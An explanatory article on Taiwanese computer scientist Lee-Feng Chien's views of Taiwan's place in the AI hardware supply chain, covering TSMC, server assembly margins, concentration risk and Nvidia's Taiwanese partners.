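# Lee-Feng Chien on Taiwan's place in the global AI hardware supply chain

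## Who Chien is and how the AI hardware chain works

Lee-Feng Chien (簡立峰, also written Chien Lee-feng) is a Taiwanese computer scientist who ran Google's office in Taiwan from 2006 to 2020 and now comments widely on the island's AI industry. His main subject is how Taiwan earns money from AI, which it does chiefly through hardware. Taiwanese companies make most of the advanced chips that AI models run on and assemble most of the machines that hold them, while American and Chinese companies build the best-known models. Chien thinks this hardware is Taiwan's great opportunity, but that Taiwan depends too much on one company, the chipmaker TSMC, and does too little with data and software.

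### Career and interests

Chien earned his doctorate at National Taiwan University in 1991 with research on Chinese language models, according to Taiwan AI Academy's *AI Policy, Taiwan's Choices* (2025), the programme entry for a panel he sat on. A language model is a program that uses statistics from a large body of text to estimate which words are likely to come next. Chien explained the idea to radio listeners in 2023 with the unfinished sentence "the weather today is very". He said a dictionary offers a huge number of ways to go on, but a speaker thinks only of "good" or "bad", and someone who has just heard about wind and heavy rain will say "bad". In the transcript, Taiwan FactCheck Center's *AI迎來真正「電腦」時代* (2023), the host credits him with a thesis on *large* language models. Those also predict the next word, but they came more than 25 years after his thesis.

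Chien was a researcher at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, from 1993 to 2006, the last three years as deputy director of its Institute of Information Science. NPUST's *專題演講三* (2026), a speaker's CV from a Taiwanese university, adds that he advised Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia for part of that time. Google then made him its first managing director in Taiwan, where he says he was responsible for Chinese-language search worldwide. The Taiwan AI Academy biography says he turned the office into "the largest R&D center in Asia", which presumably means Google's largest and may be generous, since conference biographies tend to flatter their subjects.

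He began a second career almost as soon as he left. Appier (2020) announced on 11 February 2020 that he had joined its board. The company sells AI software, mostly for marketing, and later listed its shares in Japan. He also joined the board of iKala, another Taiwanese AI company, and co-founded an angel fund, which invests in companies at a very early stage. In the radio interview, he counted Appier, iKala and the travel-booking site KKday among the start-ups he had helped expand abroad.

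According to his January 2026 CV, the fullest list of his current posts, Chien is an independent director of Appier, KKday, the chip designer Airoha, the food and retail group Uni-President and the computer maker ASUS. He also represents the government's shareholding on the board of Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telephone company, and teaches part-time at National Taiwan University. Appier's *Board of Director* page confirms his seat there and lists him on the audit and supervisory committee. It is unclear whether he is still a director of iKala. Zonebourse's *Lee-Feng Chien*, an investors' profile, dates that directorship from 2020, and the September 2025 biography still mentions it, but the January 2026 CV does not.

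He also has a government role. In November 2026, BusinessNext's *簡立峰：硬體是台灣最大護城河* (2026) described him as innovation-economy adviser to the Economic Development Committee of the Executive Yuan, Taiwan's cabinet. The CV also calls him an adviser to the committee, while the 2025 biography calls him a member. In either role, he has some part in the policy he comments on.

Chien therefore has a personal stake in software. If Taiwan spends more on it, companies he directs and start-ups he backs stand to gain, so his case for a shift toward software needs independent support. But he also has reasons to speak well of hardware, because ASUS builds servers and personal computers, and Airoha depends on chip sales.

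### One server, from order to delivery

Demand for this equipment starts with the models. Chien told his radio audience in 2023 that training a large language model took about 10,000 GPUs and cost about ten million US dollars a run, and that a disappointing result meant another run. His figures are long out of date, and the largest training runs now cost far more. A GPU, or graphics processing unit, is the kind of chip that does most AI computation. It carries out many simple calculations at once, which suits a model made of billions of adjustable numbers. An AI server is a computer built around GPUs or similar chips. Its owner usually installs it with thousands of others in a data centre, a building that supplies power, cooling and network connections.

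The AI hardware supply chain consists of the companies that design, make, package and assemble AI chips and servers. The buyer at the end of the chain is most often a cloud company such as Amazon, Microsoft or Google, which rents out computing over the internet and also uses much of it for its own AI. Large buyers affect even the start of the chain because they book factory capacity well ahead. DIGITIMES's *主權AI是樁好生意？* (July 2026) attributes most of the shortage of memory, power chips and passive components (small parts, such as capacitors, that steady the current on a circuit board) to such bookings. A cloud company's order can leave makers of other products short of parts before any servers are assembled.

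Suppose the order is for servers with Nvidia GPUs. Nvidia, a Californian company, designs the chip but owns no chip factories. Its engineers use specialised software to lay out billions of transistors, the tiny switches that do the computing. The leading suppliers of that software, Synopsys and Cadence, are also American, so this first step takes place largely outside Taiwan. Taiwan has its own chip design companies, the largest of which is MediaTek, but they don't lead in GPUs.

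Nvidia sends the finished design to TSMC (Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company), a foundry that manufactures chips other companies have designed. In *台灣高度集中的產業聚落優勢 AI巨頭為何離不開這座島嶼*, a column on why the AI giants cannot leave Taiwan, Brown (2026) credits TSMC's founder Morris Chang with the model of a company that only manufactures. Brown points out that this model let firms like Nvidia work on new chips without first spending billions of dollars on a plant.

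Inside the plant, machines coat a silicon disc, called a wafer, with a light-sensitive layer, project part of the circuit onto it, etch the pattern and add new material. They repeat these steps layer by layer for months. Taiwan depends on other countries for much of this equipment. The Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest patterns, and much of the remaining equipment comes from the United States and Japan. Chien said in 2023 that AI chips could only come from TSMC in Taiwan. That was roughly true of Nvidia's best GPUs at the time, but TSMC has since begun to make Nvidia chips in Arizona.

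A bare GPU would spend much of its time waiting for data. The next step, advanced packaging, shortens the wait by setting the processor and several stacks of very fast memory side by side on a thin base with extremely fine wiring, so data travels millimetres instead of crossing a circuit board. TSMC does much of this work itself, and ASE, another Taiwanese company, is the world's largest specialist in packaging and testing chips. The memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and the American company Micron. Micron does some of its work at large memory factories in Taiwan, but no Taiwanese company is among the leading suppliers of this type of memory.

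The packaged chip goes onto a printed circuit board, together with ordinary processors and network chips. Taiwanese companies are strong in this part of the chain, which gets less attention than TSMC. Unimicron makes boards and the small carriers beneath the chips, and Delta Electronics makes power supplies. One rack of Nvidia's Blackwell generation, introduced in 2024, holds 72 GPUs and draws about 120 kilowatts, roughly the average demand of a hundred American homes. Air can't remove that much heat from so small a space, so pumps push liquid through metal plates on the chips.

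In the next step, assembly, Foxconn (formally Hon Hai), Quanta and Wistron fit the boards into trays and the trays into racks, connect the cables and cooling pipes, run each rack under load to find faults, and ship it. All three built their businesses as contract manufacturers, companies that build equipment sold or used under another company's name. A system integrator designs and delivers a whole working system, instead of supplying one part or doing the assembly alone.

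The difference affects profit, which is usually measured by gross margin, the share of sales revenue left after the direct cost of making the goods. A company that sells a rack for $100 after spending $94 on parts and factory labour has a gross margin of 6 per cent, and must still pay for research and administration out of that. In July 2026 Chien argued that some Taiwanese manufacturers had already moved into system integration and could expect higher margins from it, as TechNews' *不只台積電，這三家台灣公司市值也進入全球 150 大* (2026) reported.

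After delivery, the cloud company connects the racks and runs AI models on them, so the business leaves Taiwanese hands again. Chien said in 2023 that this was because only a few companies, nearly all of them American or Chinese, had both the computing power and the data to train the largest models. Taiwan's strength thus lies in the middle of the chain, between the design of the GPU and the use of the finished server. *台灣供應鏈新戰略* (王, 2026) reports that TSMC, ASE, Unimicron and Foxconn, which together cover much of that middle, appeared on stage with MediaTek in September 2026 to discuss capacity and expansion abroad.

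### How large Taiwan's share is

Brown wrote in August 2026 that Taiwan accounts for more than 90 per cent of the world's most advanced chips and "most" of its AI servers. Both claims are widely repeated, but Brown gives no source or year for either.

The chip figure covers only manufacturing, and Taiwan's part in design is much smaller. It also covers only the "most advanced" chips, not the older, simpler ones that go into cars and household appliances and make up most of the world's output by number. A similar, much-quoted figure comes from a 2021 study by the Boston Consulting Group and the American Semiconductor Industry Association. They found that in 2019 Taiwan had 92 per cent of the world's factory capacity for logic chips (chips that process data rather than store it) of the generations below 10 nanometres, and South Korea had the rest. The nanometre label names a generation of manufacturing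 technology, and a smaller number means a newer one. By 2026 the industry had moved several generations past 10 nanometres and TSMC had a plant running in Arizona, so the 2019 percentage may no longer be accurate. It is safe to say that Taiwan makes the great majority of such chips, but an exact share for 2026 would need a new count of clearly defined generations.

Nearly all of those chips come from TSMC, so this high share is also the clearest example of concentration risk, the danger that trouble at one company, industry or customer harms the whole economy.

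Brown says Taiwan itself builds "most" servers, which means only more than half, but its share depends on whether servers are counted by the company's nationality or by where they are assembled. The Taiwanese companies Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron also assemble servers in Mexico and the United States, so the wages and much of the local spending from that work go to those countries. Counting by company will give Taiwan a higher share and is more useful for judging who controls the business. To estimate jobs in Taiwan, or what a blockade or an earthquake would stop, it is better to count by place of assembly. Parts complicate the count further, because a rack assembled in Texas may still be full of components from Taiwan, where Nvidia alone has some 150 partners for its newest system.

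### The record of his views

Chien's views mostly come from talks and interviews that other people have written up. The long first-hand source is the transcript of a 2023 radio interview. Short reports can leave out much of what he said. For example, *AI讓我們八十分才算及格*, by 吳 and 張, presents the same interview as an article on education and office work and leaves out everything he said about chips and Taiwan's supply chain. The reports from 2026 give even less detail. BusinessNext has one quoted sentence and a short paraphrase at the start of an article about two start-ups, and TechNews carries a magazine's account of a talk.

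Chien has spent decades in the industry and is a better guide to its direction than to quantities, so his spoken figures also need checking. For example, he told the radio audience that a model with 175 billion connections was about the size of a human brain, but the usual estimate for the brain is around a hundred trillion.

Dated occasions on which he spoke about Taiwan's place in AI include:

- **28 December 2022.** Interview with the technology newspaper DIGITIMES, a month after the release of ChatGPT. Lin and Wu, in *Lee-Feng Chien, former Google Taiwan director, on why IC design sector breeds…*, report his forecast that AI's appetite for computing would keep benefiting Taiwan's server and hardware makers.
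- **Autumn 2023.** Interview on Taiwan's National Education Radio, with a transcript dated 3 October. It covers language models, chips, Taiwan's shortage of data and the prospects of its software companies.
- **21 July 2026.** Talk at the fiftieth-anniversary forum of the Taiwan Institute of Economic Research, on manufacturers that become system integrators.
- **19–21 November 2026.** Talk at Meet Taipei, a start-up fair, where he called hardware Taiwan's biggest moat and urged founders to make existing hardware smarter with software and AI.

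## Why he sees hardware as Taiwan's opportunity

Chien built his case for hardware over three years. In 2023 he explained why suppliers would profit from AI, and by 2026 he was discussing how they could keep more of the money.

### Selling shovels

In his 2023 radio interview, Chien compared AI to mining, saying that the whole world was digging for ore and Taiwan was selling the shovels. He was referring to the California gold rush, in which, he said, the shovel sellers made money first and only a few of the diggers found anything. In the Taiwan FactCheck Center transcript, he moves directly from this comparison to chips, saying that ChatGPT needs an enormous amount of computation, which takes a new kind of computer, and that Taiwan has the whole supply chain for building it.

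The argument depends on AI developers carrying more risk than their hardware suppliers. OpenAI, Google and their rivals buy computing power before they know whether their next model will attract customers. TSMC and the server makers sell to all of them, so they don't have to pick the winner as long as the developers keep competing. If Google's model beats OpenAI's, OpenAI has still paid for its servers, and Google will probably want more.

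The growth has continued so far. TSMC (2026) reported revenue of NT$2,404 billion for January to June 2026, 35.6 per cent more than a year earlier. DIGITIMES reported in August that Taiwan's listed companies together earned a record NT$3.4 trillion in the same six months, though that total includes companies that have little to do with AI. *台經院 50 週年高峰論壇智庫、政府、產業攜手擘劃台灣下一個50經濟藍圖* (Chen, 2026), a news report on the July forum where Chien also spoke, says the economy minister, Kung Ming-hsin, put Taiwan's growth over the past two years at 8.7 and 9.6 per cent, the highest in almost four decades. Kung credited the government's infrastructure and industrial policy.

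Like Chien, Fortune (2026) used the picks-and-shovels comparison in an August article. In it, Sherman Lin of the Taiwan Stock Exchange attributed Taiwan's edge to its whole AI ecosystem rather than to one or two companies.

### From CPUs to GPUs

At a forum in Taipei in March 2024, Chien said AI was starting a revolution in computing, the Taipei Times reported. He said the central processing units (CPUs) that computers used to rely on needed an update, and that Taiwan's chips were crucial for the new GPUs. A CPU, the general-purpose chip in every computer, has a modest number of powerful cores that work through varied instructions quickly, while a GPU has thousands of simpler cores.

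Taiwan gains from this shift because TSMC makes Nvidia's GPUs. For decades most server CPUs came from Intel, which made them in its own plants, so little of the money spent on them went to TSMC. When a cloud company spends less on Intel's CPUs and more on Nvidia's GPUs, part of its budget moves to Taiwan. This is probably the soundest step in Chien's argument, although the word "update" suggests that GPUs replace CPUs. The two work together, and the Nvidia rack with 72 GPUs also holds 36 CPUs, which TSMC makes too.

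Chien added that Taiwan's PC industry saw "ample opportunities in AI servers". Servers need many of the same parts as PCs, such as circuit boards, power supplies and cooling, and the same companies had long built both. Quanta was for years the world's largest maker of laptops, and Wistron began as the manufacturing arm of the PC brand Acer. His forecast has held up well for these contract manufacturers. Wistron climbed 298 places in the 2026 Fortune Global 500, the largest jump of any company, with revenue of US$70.18 billion, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC breaks into Fortune Global 500 top 100 for first time* (2026). But the list ranks companies by revenue, which for a server maker can include the price of expensive GPUs that it buys and passes on, so Wistron's profit may not have grown as fast.

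Chien's claims about PCs themselves are harder to support. In 2023 he argued that Taiwan had missed out on smartphones because its PC business was too successful, and that it would now make up for this with the "AI PC", a personal computer that can run AI models on its own chips. He mentioned that ASUS, on whose board he now sits, was already using the term. The big gains since then have come from servers in data centres rather than PCs.

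### From assembler to system integrator

According to TechNews, Chien said in his July 2026 talk that he expected the move into system integration to bring the companies that assemble the machines higher margins and more service business, and to widen the supply chain around them.

In that report's headline, TechNews counts three Taiwanese companies besides TSMC among the world's 150 most valuable but doesn't name them. At the end of March, TSMC ranked ninth and was the only Taiwanese company in the top 100, according to *全球百大企業排名調查 台積電市值翻倍躍居第9名* (2026), a report by the news agency CNA on a ranking by the accounting firm PwC. Taiwanese often call TSMC the "sacred mountain" that protects the country, and in 2023 Chien hoped that AI would produce enough companies like it to form a mountain range. Still, a high market value mostly reflects what investors expect a company to earn, so the headline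 doesn't show whether integration raises margins.

An assembler could raise its margin by making parts it now buys. Suppose it spends NT$94 to build a NT$100 rack, including NT$10 paid to a cooling specialist whose own costs are NT$7. If the assembler learns to make the cooling system for NT$7, its costs fall to NT$91 and its gross margin rises from 6 to 9 per cent, because it keeps the NT$3 that was the specialist's profit. It may also be able to charge for design, installation and maintenance, which use few bought parts. But it has to match the specialist on quality and cost, and pay for the engineers who make that possible.

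Several manufacturers are trying something similar. Michael Chiang (蔣集恆), Foxconn's rotating chief executive, said in October 2026 that "vertical integration", not mere "vertical aggregation", sets Foxconn apart. He presumably meant that owning many stages of production is worth little unless they work together. In DIGITIMES's *（HHTD26）鴻海蔣集恆：1+1遠大於2 精密加工與跨時區協作構成競爭門檻* (2026), he names precision machining and cooperation across time zones as the barriers to competitors. Husn-Shu Chien's master's thesis, *A Strategic Analysis of Company A's Entry into the Server Market* (2026), examines an entry into AI servers that combines cooling, power and system design. The company appears to be Compal, another laptop manufacturer. Brown's column on Taiwan's industry describes a further move from racks to complete data centres.

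One example of Chien's point about wider supply chains is the logistics company 建新國際, which spent fifty years mainly as a customs broker. It has put more than NT$3.2 billion into a temperature-controlled warehouse at the port of Taipei, where it already stores server racks for a leading American GPU company, according to BusinessNext's *50年報關老店搶賺AI財！建新砸32億蓋「超級冰箱」，如何打進GPU龍頭供應鏈？* (2026).

### What each company keeps from NT$100

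The table's rounded figures, taken from the companies' annual results for 2024, allow a rough test of the claim about margins. TSMC's gross margin has since passed 60 per cent. Delta Electronics represents companies that sell whole power and cooling systems, although it also sells single components and factory equipment. Foxconn's figure covers phones as well as servers.

| Company | Main business | Gross profit from NT$100 of sales | Left after research and overheads |
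|---|---|---|---|
| TSMC | Making chips | NT$56 | NT$46 |
| Delta Electronics | Power and cooling | NT$32 | NT$11 |
| Foxconn | Assembly | NT$6 | NT$3 |

This comparison supports Chien less than it first appears to. Delta keeps about five times as much gross profit as Foxconn from the same sales, but it spends heavily on research and selling. After those costs, its lead shrinks from NT$26 to NT$8 per NT$100 of sales. Delta also earned its margin by designing power electronics, which it has done for decades, rather than by starting as an assembler and adding services.

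A fairer test would follow one assembler as it moves into integration. Foxconn's gross margin stayed close to 6 per cent in every year from 2021 to 2024, while it was building more and more AI servers. This may not count against the claim, because the margin also depends on who buys the GPUs. If an assembler buys NT$70 of GPUs for a NT$100 rack and makes a gross profit of NT$6, its margin is 6 per cent. If the customer supplies the GPUs, the assembler bills only NT$30 for the same work, and the same NT$6 profit is a 20 per cent margin. As GPUs get more expensive, an assembler that buys them can do more valuable work and still report a flat margin, so gross profit per rack in NT dollars would be a better measure of what Chien has in mind.

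A company can also earn high margins without integrating anything. King Slide makes the metal rails that let technicians slide servers out of racks, and its gross profit is well over half its sales. At an investment conference in July 2026, its general manager, Lin Shu-chen, attributed this to technical barriers built up over many years, not to price, DIGITIMES reported. Investors seem to reward such positions. In April 2026, Delta was worth US$152 billion, more than Foxconn and Quanta together, according to the broker Capital.com's *Largest Taiwan companies by market cap 2026* (2026). Yet Foxconn's 2024 sales were about sixteen times Delta's. On this evidence, high margins go to companies that make something few others can, and integration helps an assembler if it makes the assembler one of those companies.

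### Nvidia's ties to Taiwan

Chien has said fairly little about Nvidia. In 2023 he credited it with leading the design of GPUs. He also thought its chips were selling well because companies feared leaking their data to ChatGPT and wanted their own servers to train models on. Some companies did buy chips for this reason, but cloud companies have turned out to be much larger buyers.

Nvidia's co-founder, Jensen Huang, gave the best-known figures on its Taiwanese network at the Computex trade fair in Taipei in June 2026. He said that each system of the Vera Rubin platform, the successor to Blackwell, has nearly two million components, and that about 150 Taiwanese partners build them in more than 350 factories. Brown repeats these numbers as proof of how much Nvidia depends on the island. They show how wide the network is, but the partners could include easily replaced bracket makers as well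 as companies as hard to replace as TSMC. Huang also had good reason to be generous to the suppliers because he was speaking in their home city.

Brown is more persuasive on why the network is hard to move. Thousands of specialised firms are clustered in a few industrial corridors. If Nvidia makes a chip that runs hotter, the metal plate that cools it has to change, which may shift the pipes and then the layout of the tray. In Taiwan, the engineers responsible for these parts can meet the same afternoon. Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year, and each round of changes would take much longer if the suppliers were spread over three continents.

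Nvidia also plans a headquarters in Taipei. In May 2025, Huang announced a large new office, called Constellation, in the Beitou-Shilin technology park in the north of the city. It would put more of Nvidia's engineers near the people who build its machines. But an office is a weaker commitment than a factory, and it doesn't require Nvidia to place orders in Taiwan.

### Hardware as a moat

At the Meet Taipei fair in November 2026, Chien called hardware Taiwan's biggest moat, an investor's word for an advantage that competitors can't easily copy. BusinessNext, which helps organise the fair, reports that he based the claim on how complete the supply chain is, from consumer electronics and industrial computers to semiconductors. This claim is broader than the one about shovels. It covers products well outside the data centre and implies that the advantage will last.

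The same article describes Minimis, an Australian start-up that has designed sports glasses with a processor from Taiwan's MediaTek. The glasses show a cyclist's speed, heart rate and route on a tiny screen. The company's technology chief, Paul Skevington, came to Taipei five times in 2026 to look for a manufacturer. His visits show that Taiwan's reputation draws customers from far away, but not yet that only Taiwan could make the glasses, which were still at the prototype stage.

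The industry's history gives the claim better support. In *供應鏈．遠上寒山*, lecture slides from National Taiwan University, the economist 吳聰敏 (2025) traces Taiwan's electronics industry back to 1964, when foreign companies began setting up plants on the island. Local firms started with labour-intensive assembly of television sets and later made picture tubes and other parts. By 2017 Taiwan's output of electronic components was worth 16.8 times its output of computers, and he concludes that its electronics industry could as well be called a components industry. Taiwan's protection from competitors therefore lies mainly in its ability to make parts. Final assembly is easier to move to Mexico or Texas, and some has already moved there.

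Others in the industry worry about complacency. Chen reports that at the July forum, Quanta's chief technology officer, Ted Chang (張嘉淵), warned that past success in hardware easily turns into a habit of thought.

### When the shovel sellers lose

Protection from competitors doesn't guarantee demand. Hardware suppliers prosper whichever AI companies succeed, but they suffer if all of those companies stop building. Makers of AI servers face a further risk, because their orders can collapse even if nobody stops using AI. For example, a cloud company might have 1,000 racks, each of which lasts five years. In a year of fast growth, it buys 200 racks to replace old ones and 500 to expand, 700 in all. If it decides the next year that 1,500 racks are enough, it needs only 300 replacements. Its suppliers lose 57 per cent of their orders, even though its customers are using as much AI as before.

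There is no sign of such a stop yet. The Taiwanese broker KGI (2026) wrote in July that the market expected five large cloud companies to invest more than US$1 trillion in 2027. But it also calculated that in early 2026 their investment had reached 75 per cent of the cash from their operations. KGI thought most of them could pay for another year or two of increases. After that, they would presumably have to earn more from AI or borrow.

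Lecture slides from Academia Sinica cite a JPMorgan estimate that the world will invest US$5 trillion in AI infrastructure by 2030. By the same estimate, investors would need about US$650 billion a year in extra revenue to earn a 10 per cent return, equivalent to US$35 a month from every iPhone user in the world. The slides express doubt that AI products can earn so much. They also describe a deal in which the chip designer AMD gave OpenAI the right to buy up to a tenth of AMD's shares at one cent each, to encourage it to buy AMD's chips. TSMC manufactures AMD's most advanced chips, so some of TSMC's orders depend on AMD helping its own customer to pay.

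If spending did fall, Nvidia could order fewer chips, but the cost of the machines TSMC has already bought would keep reducing its profits even when they stood idle. Plant and equipment make up 56 per cent of TSMC's assets and only 8 per cent of Nvidia's, according to BusinessNext's *台積電56%資產押在廠房設備，輝達只有8%！為何同樣做晶片，資產結構差這麼多？* (2026).

Nvidia's customers can also design their own AI chips. Amazon, for example, uses its Trainium chips in its data centres alongside Nvidia's GPUs. KGI's *AWS Trainium 3 放量出貨，推升 2H26 AI 成長動能* (2026) puts Trainium shipments at 1.6 million chips in 2025 and forecasts 2.4 million for 2026 and at least 3.3 million for 2027. This threatens Nvidia far more than Taiwan, since TSMC makes Trainium 3 as well as Nvidia's chips. Chien's argument therefore still holds almost entirely for TSMC. A Taiwanese company that has built its business around Nvidia's designs may fare worse,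 because it has to win a place in each new customer's supply chain.

The assemblers have the least bargaining power. Nvidia designs its racks down to the cables, and Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron all build them from nearly the same drawings, so a buyer who dislikes one company's price can go to another. This limits how much the move into system integration can raise margins, because an assembler can charge more only for the parts of the system that its customer hasn't already designed.

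## His warnings about one company, data and software

Chien made most of his warnings in one talk at an AI forum in Taipei in March 2024. He said Taiwan was among the first countries to benefit from AI, but owed this largely to TSMC, had little strength in data and hardly used the new tools. He also raised concerns about a shortage of AI talent in 2023 and again in October 2026.

### TSMC and the size of the economy

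Chien told the forum that TSMC's market value was almost as large as Taiwan's annual GDP. According to the Taipei Times, he called relying on "one single industry or even one single company" a top risk. His comparison was about right, since TSMC was worth roughly NT$20 trillion at the time and GDP in 2023 had been about NT$23.5 trillion.

TSMC's market value has since overtaken Taiwan's GDP. In the Academia Sinica slides of December 2025, Shih Jun-ji, an economist and former vice-premier, put it at NT$35.92 trillion, 1.4 times the GDP of 2024. By 23 September 2026 it had reached NT$64.83 trillion, according to 香港中通社's *台股總市值超5.3萬億美元 躋身全球第四* (2026). That is 2.4 times the 2025 GDP forecast in Shih's slides, NT$26.89 trillion. The ratio to 2026 GDP will be lower, perhaps around two, because the economy has grown so fast.

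These ratios sound worse than they are. They divide TSMC's market value at one moment by Taiwan's GDP for a whole year. The market value reflects the profits that investors expect from TSMC over many years, including those from its plants abroad, and foreigners own roughly 70 per cent of the shares. The calculation is like dividing the price of a family's flat by the family's yearly income, and the result can double just because flats have become more expensive. TSMC's value rose by 80 per cent between December and September, far faster than its sales.

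Finland went through something similar with the phone maker Nokia, and its experience shows that a company's production matters more to a country's economy than its share price. At its peak in 2000, Nokia was worth more than twice Finland's GDP. Its shares then lost about three-quarters of their value in two years, yet the Finnish economy kept growing. The serious damage came about a decade later, when Nokia's phone business collapsed and production and jobs went with it.

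The fairest figure to compare with GDP is a company's value added, its sales minus what it buys from other companies, because GDP is the sum of value added across the economy. Adding up TSMC's operating profit, depreciation and employee pay gives a rough estimate of about NT$2.25 trillion for 2024. The other figures in the table follow from Shih's slides.

| Measure | TSMC's size |
|---|---|
| Market value compared with GDP | 141 per cent |
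| Share of the Taiwanese stock market | 43 per cent |
| Tax paid, compared with all corporate income tax | 22 per cent |
| Revenue compared with GDP | 11 per cent |
| Value added compared with GDP | about 9 per cent |

If TSMC lost a third of its output for a year, GDP would therefore fall by about 3 per cent, not counting losses at TSMC's suppliers. That would be a deep recession. Taiwan's economy shrank by about 1.6 per cent in 2009, during the global financial crisis. But the damage would be much smaller than readers might infer from a ratio of 141 per cent.

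TSMC has grown since then. CNA's *5000大企業總營收首破48.5兆元 台積電登三冠王* (2026) reports that Taiwan's 5,000 largest companies earned almost NT$5.8 trillion after tax in 2025. TSMC earned about NT$1.7 trillion of that, or roughly 30 per cent, with only 8 per cent of their revenue.

Taiwan's exports depend heavily on the wider industry. Electronic components and computing equipment made up about three-quarters of them in 2025, up from about 65 per cent a year earlier. This share overstates what Taiwan earns, since a server shipped from Taiwan contains Korean memory and other imported parts. Most estimates put the chip industry's share of GDP at 15 to 20 per cent.

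TSMC's dominance is greatest in the stock market. On 23 September, its shares rose by only 1.6 per cent but accounted for about 317 of the main index's 357-point gain. TSMC makes up 43 per cent of the index, so a 30 per cent fall in its shares would lower the index by about 13 per cent even if no other share moved. Many Taiwanese save through a fund known by its number, 0050, which holds the largest companies. In August 2026 the commentator 劉宗夏 wrote that TSMC made up more than half of the fund, so people who buy it to spread their risk have most of that money in one company.

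### Nvidia without Jensen Huang

The worry about concentration returned in November 2026, this time because of a customer, NVIDIA. On 12 November the company announced that Jensen Huang had resigned as president, chief executive and board member with immediate effect. Finance chief Colette Kress became interim chief executive, and Harvey Jones, who once ran the chip-design software company Synopsys, became the board's first chair.

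The company gave no reason. Revell (2026), in *Colette Kress named Nvidia interim CEO as Jensen Huang's abrupt resignation raises investor concerns*, reported for Fox Business that Huang left after reports of extramarital affairs. One was with a Chinese technology executive, and Nvidia's board had said four days earlier that it would investigate the relationship, according to Martin (2026), in *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Resigns, CFO Colette Kress Named Interim Leader*. US officials reportedly believed that she was a spy, an allegation that remains unproven. Nvidia's shares fell by 12 to 14 per cent when trading opened but were only about 4 per cent down by midday, as Inquisitr's *Jensen Huang resigns as Nvidia names Colette Kress interim CEO* (2026) reported.

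The affair affected Taiwan because it drew attention to the illegal resale of AI chips. A week later, DIGITIMES reported that critics were again accusing Taiwan of relying too heavily on chips and AI servers, and predicting that the economy would collapse if that industry got into trouble.

The Taiwanese commentator 鄒志中 expects a slower effect. Huang's personal ties with Taiwanese suppliers helped them coordinate capacity and develop products with Nvidia. 鄒 argues that Nvidia may choose suppliers more on cost and compliance with export rules under a chief executive who answers to a stronger board, so Taiwanese companies could lose bargaining power even if they keep their orders. This is speculation, but it is plausible for the assemblers, which Nvidia can replace more easily than TSMC.

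He also points to a new American rule that extends export controls from AI chips to computing power rented from data centres abroad. If the rule stops Chinese companies from renting GPUs in Malaysia, for example, data centres there will need fewer servers, and TSMC, the cooling companies and the assemblers will all lose business. Taiwan has hundreds of companies in this chain, but they all depend on the same final demand, so having so many gives it little protection.

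TSMC itself depends less on Nvidia than people might think from the headlines. In 2024 its largest customer, presumably Apple, accounted for about 22 per cent of revenue and its second largest, presumably Nvidia, for about 12 per cent. Nvidia's share has grown since, but TSMC also makes chips for Nvidia's rivals.

### Whether concentration is a flaw

DIGITIMES contrasted the critics' fears with empirical research by academics and other experts, which found that steady economic development is linked to supply chain resilience and that industrial concentration is not necessarily a flaw. For example, an economy with ten industries that all need the same imported fuel may be more fragile than one with a single big industry that has spare suppliers and many customers.

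Still, recent history offers little evidence about the danger Chien has in mind. In its June 2026 paper *當前台灣產業發展之探討*, Taiwan's central bank attributes the fast growth since 2018 to the reorganisation of supply chains, orders diverted by the US-China trade dispute, the pandemic and AI, all of which raised demand for Taiwanese electronics. An industry that grew under these conditions may look resilient without having faced a long fall in demand for AI equipment.

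That month the central bank raised its forecast for growth in 2026 to 9.45 per cent, but it also named three risks of industrial concentration, including sharper economic swings and a less equal distribution of income, according to CNA's *央行：台灣躍升AI供應鏈樞紐 產業集中隱藏3大風險* (2026). The Taiwan Research Institute forecast 9.33 per cent and gave a similar warning. It said growth could suffer if companies are slow to turn AI into products that earn money or if the big technology companies become more cautious about investing, according to CNA's *台綜院大幅上修經濟成長至9.33% 示警AI浪潮下產業集中風險* (2026).

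Some signs of the unequal distribution are already visible. Among the 5,000 largest companies, the number making a loss rose by more than 40 per cent in 2025, to 772, although total profits set a record. TechNews' *科技吃肉、傳產喝湯！台積電 3.8 兆營收稱霸全台、中後段傳產卻在縮編缺人* (2026) describes weaker companies in traditional industries that are both shrinking and short of staff. The central bank's paper is less pessimistic. It attributes the split to cheap Chinese goods and American tariffs, notes that South Korea and Japan have the same split, and says most traditional manufacturers are still investing and moving to more valuable products. Both accounts can be true, because an industry's average improves when its weakest companies cut back.

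A successful industry can also harm others by using up what they need. Glenn Tiffert of the Hoover Institution, an American research centre, told a forum in September 2026 that Taiwan should keep resources for other industries while it expands chip production abroad (Focus Taiwan, *Taiwan should diversify as chip sector expands overseas*, 2026). Taiwan is short mainly of electricity, land and engineers. The danger grows while the chip industry is doing well, so a boom doesn't refute the warning.

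*Resilient Taiwan*, a volume from Lehigh University in the United States, compares Taiwan with Thailand in the 1980s, when raw farm products dominated Thai exports and left the country exposed to swings in world markets. The comparison is weak because buyers of rice or rubber could switch to another country within weeks and Thai farmers had to accept the world price, whereas TSMC's customers have few alternatives and often pay more for each new generation. The volume argues more convincingly that a large industry is most dangerous when many others are connected to it, as they are to TSMC.

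On balance, Chien was right to call Taiwan's dependence on TSMC a top risk, but he measured it by the company's share price, which is a poor guide to how Taiwan would cope with a slump. Better measures are TSMC's share of Taiwan's output and tax revenue, and the number of companies that would lose orders along with it.

### Data as the real oil

At the same forum, Chien rejected the popular idea that chips are the oil of the 21st century. "The real oil is data," he said, "and semiconductors are just a conduit." As evidence, he said that several of the world's ten most valuable companies were data companies, naming Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet (Google's parent), Meta and Amazon.

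The table compares the ten around the time of his talk with the ten at the end of March 2026. The later list comes from PwC's ranking, which 陳 (2026) reported in *台積電市值翻倍衝全球第9！PwC榜單創史上最佳 台灣躍升全球第4*.

| Group | March 2024 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Chien's data companies | Microsoft, Apple, Alphabet, Amazon, Meta | Apple, Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon, Meta |
| Chip companies | Nvidia, TSMC | Nvidia, Broadcom, TSMC |
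| Others | Saudi Aramco, Berkshire Hathaway, Eli Lilly | Saudi Aramco, Tesla |

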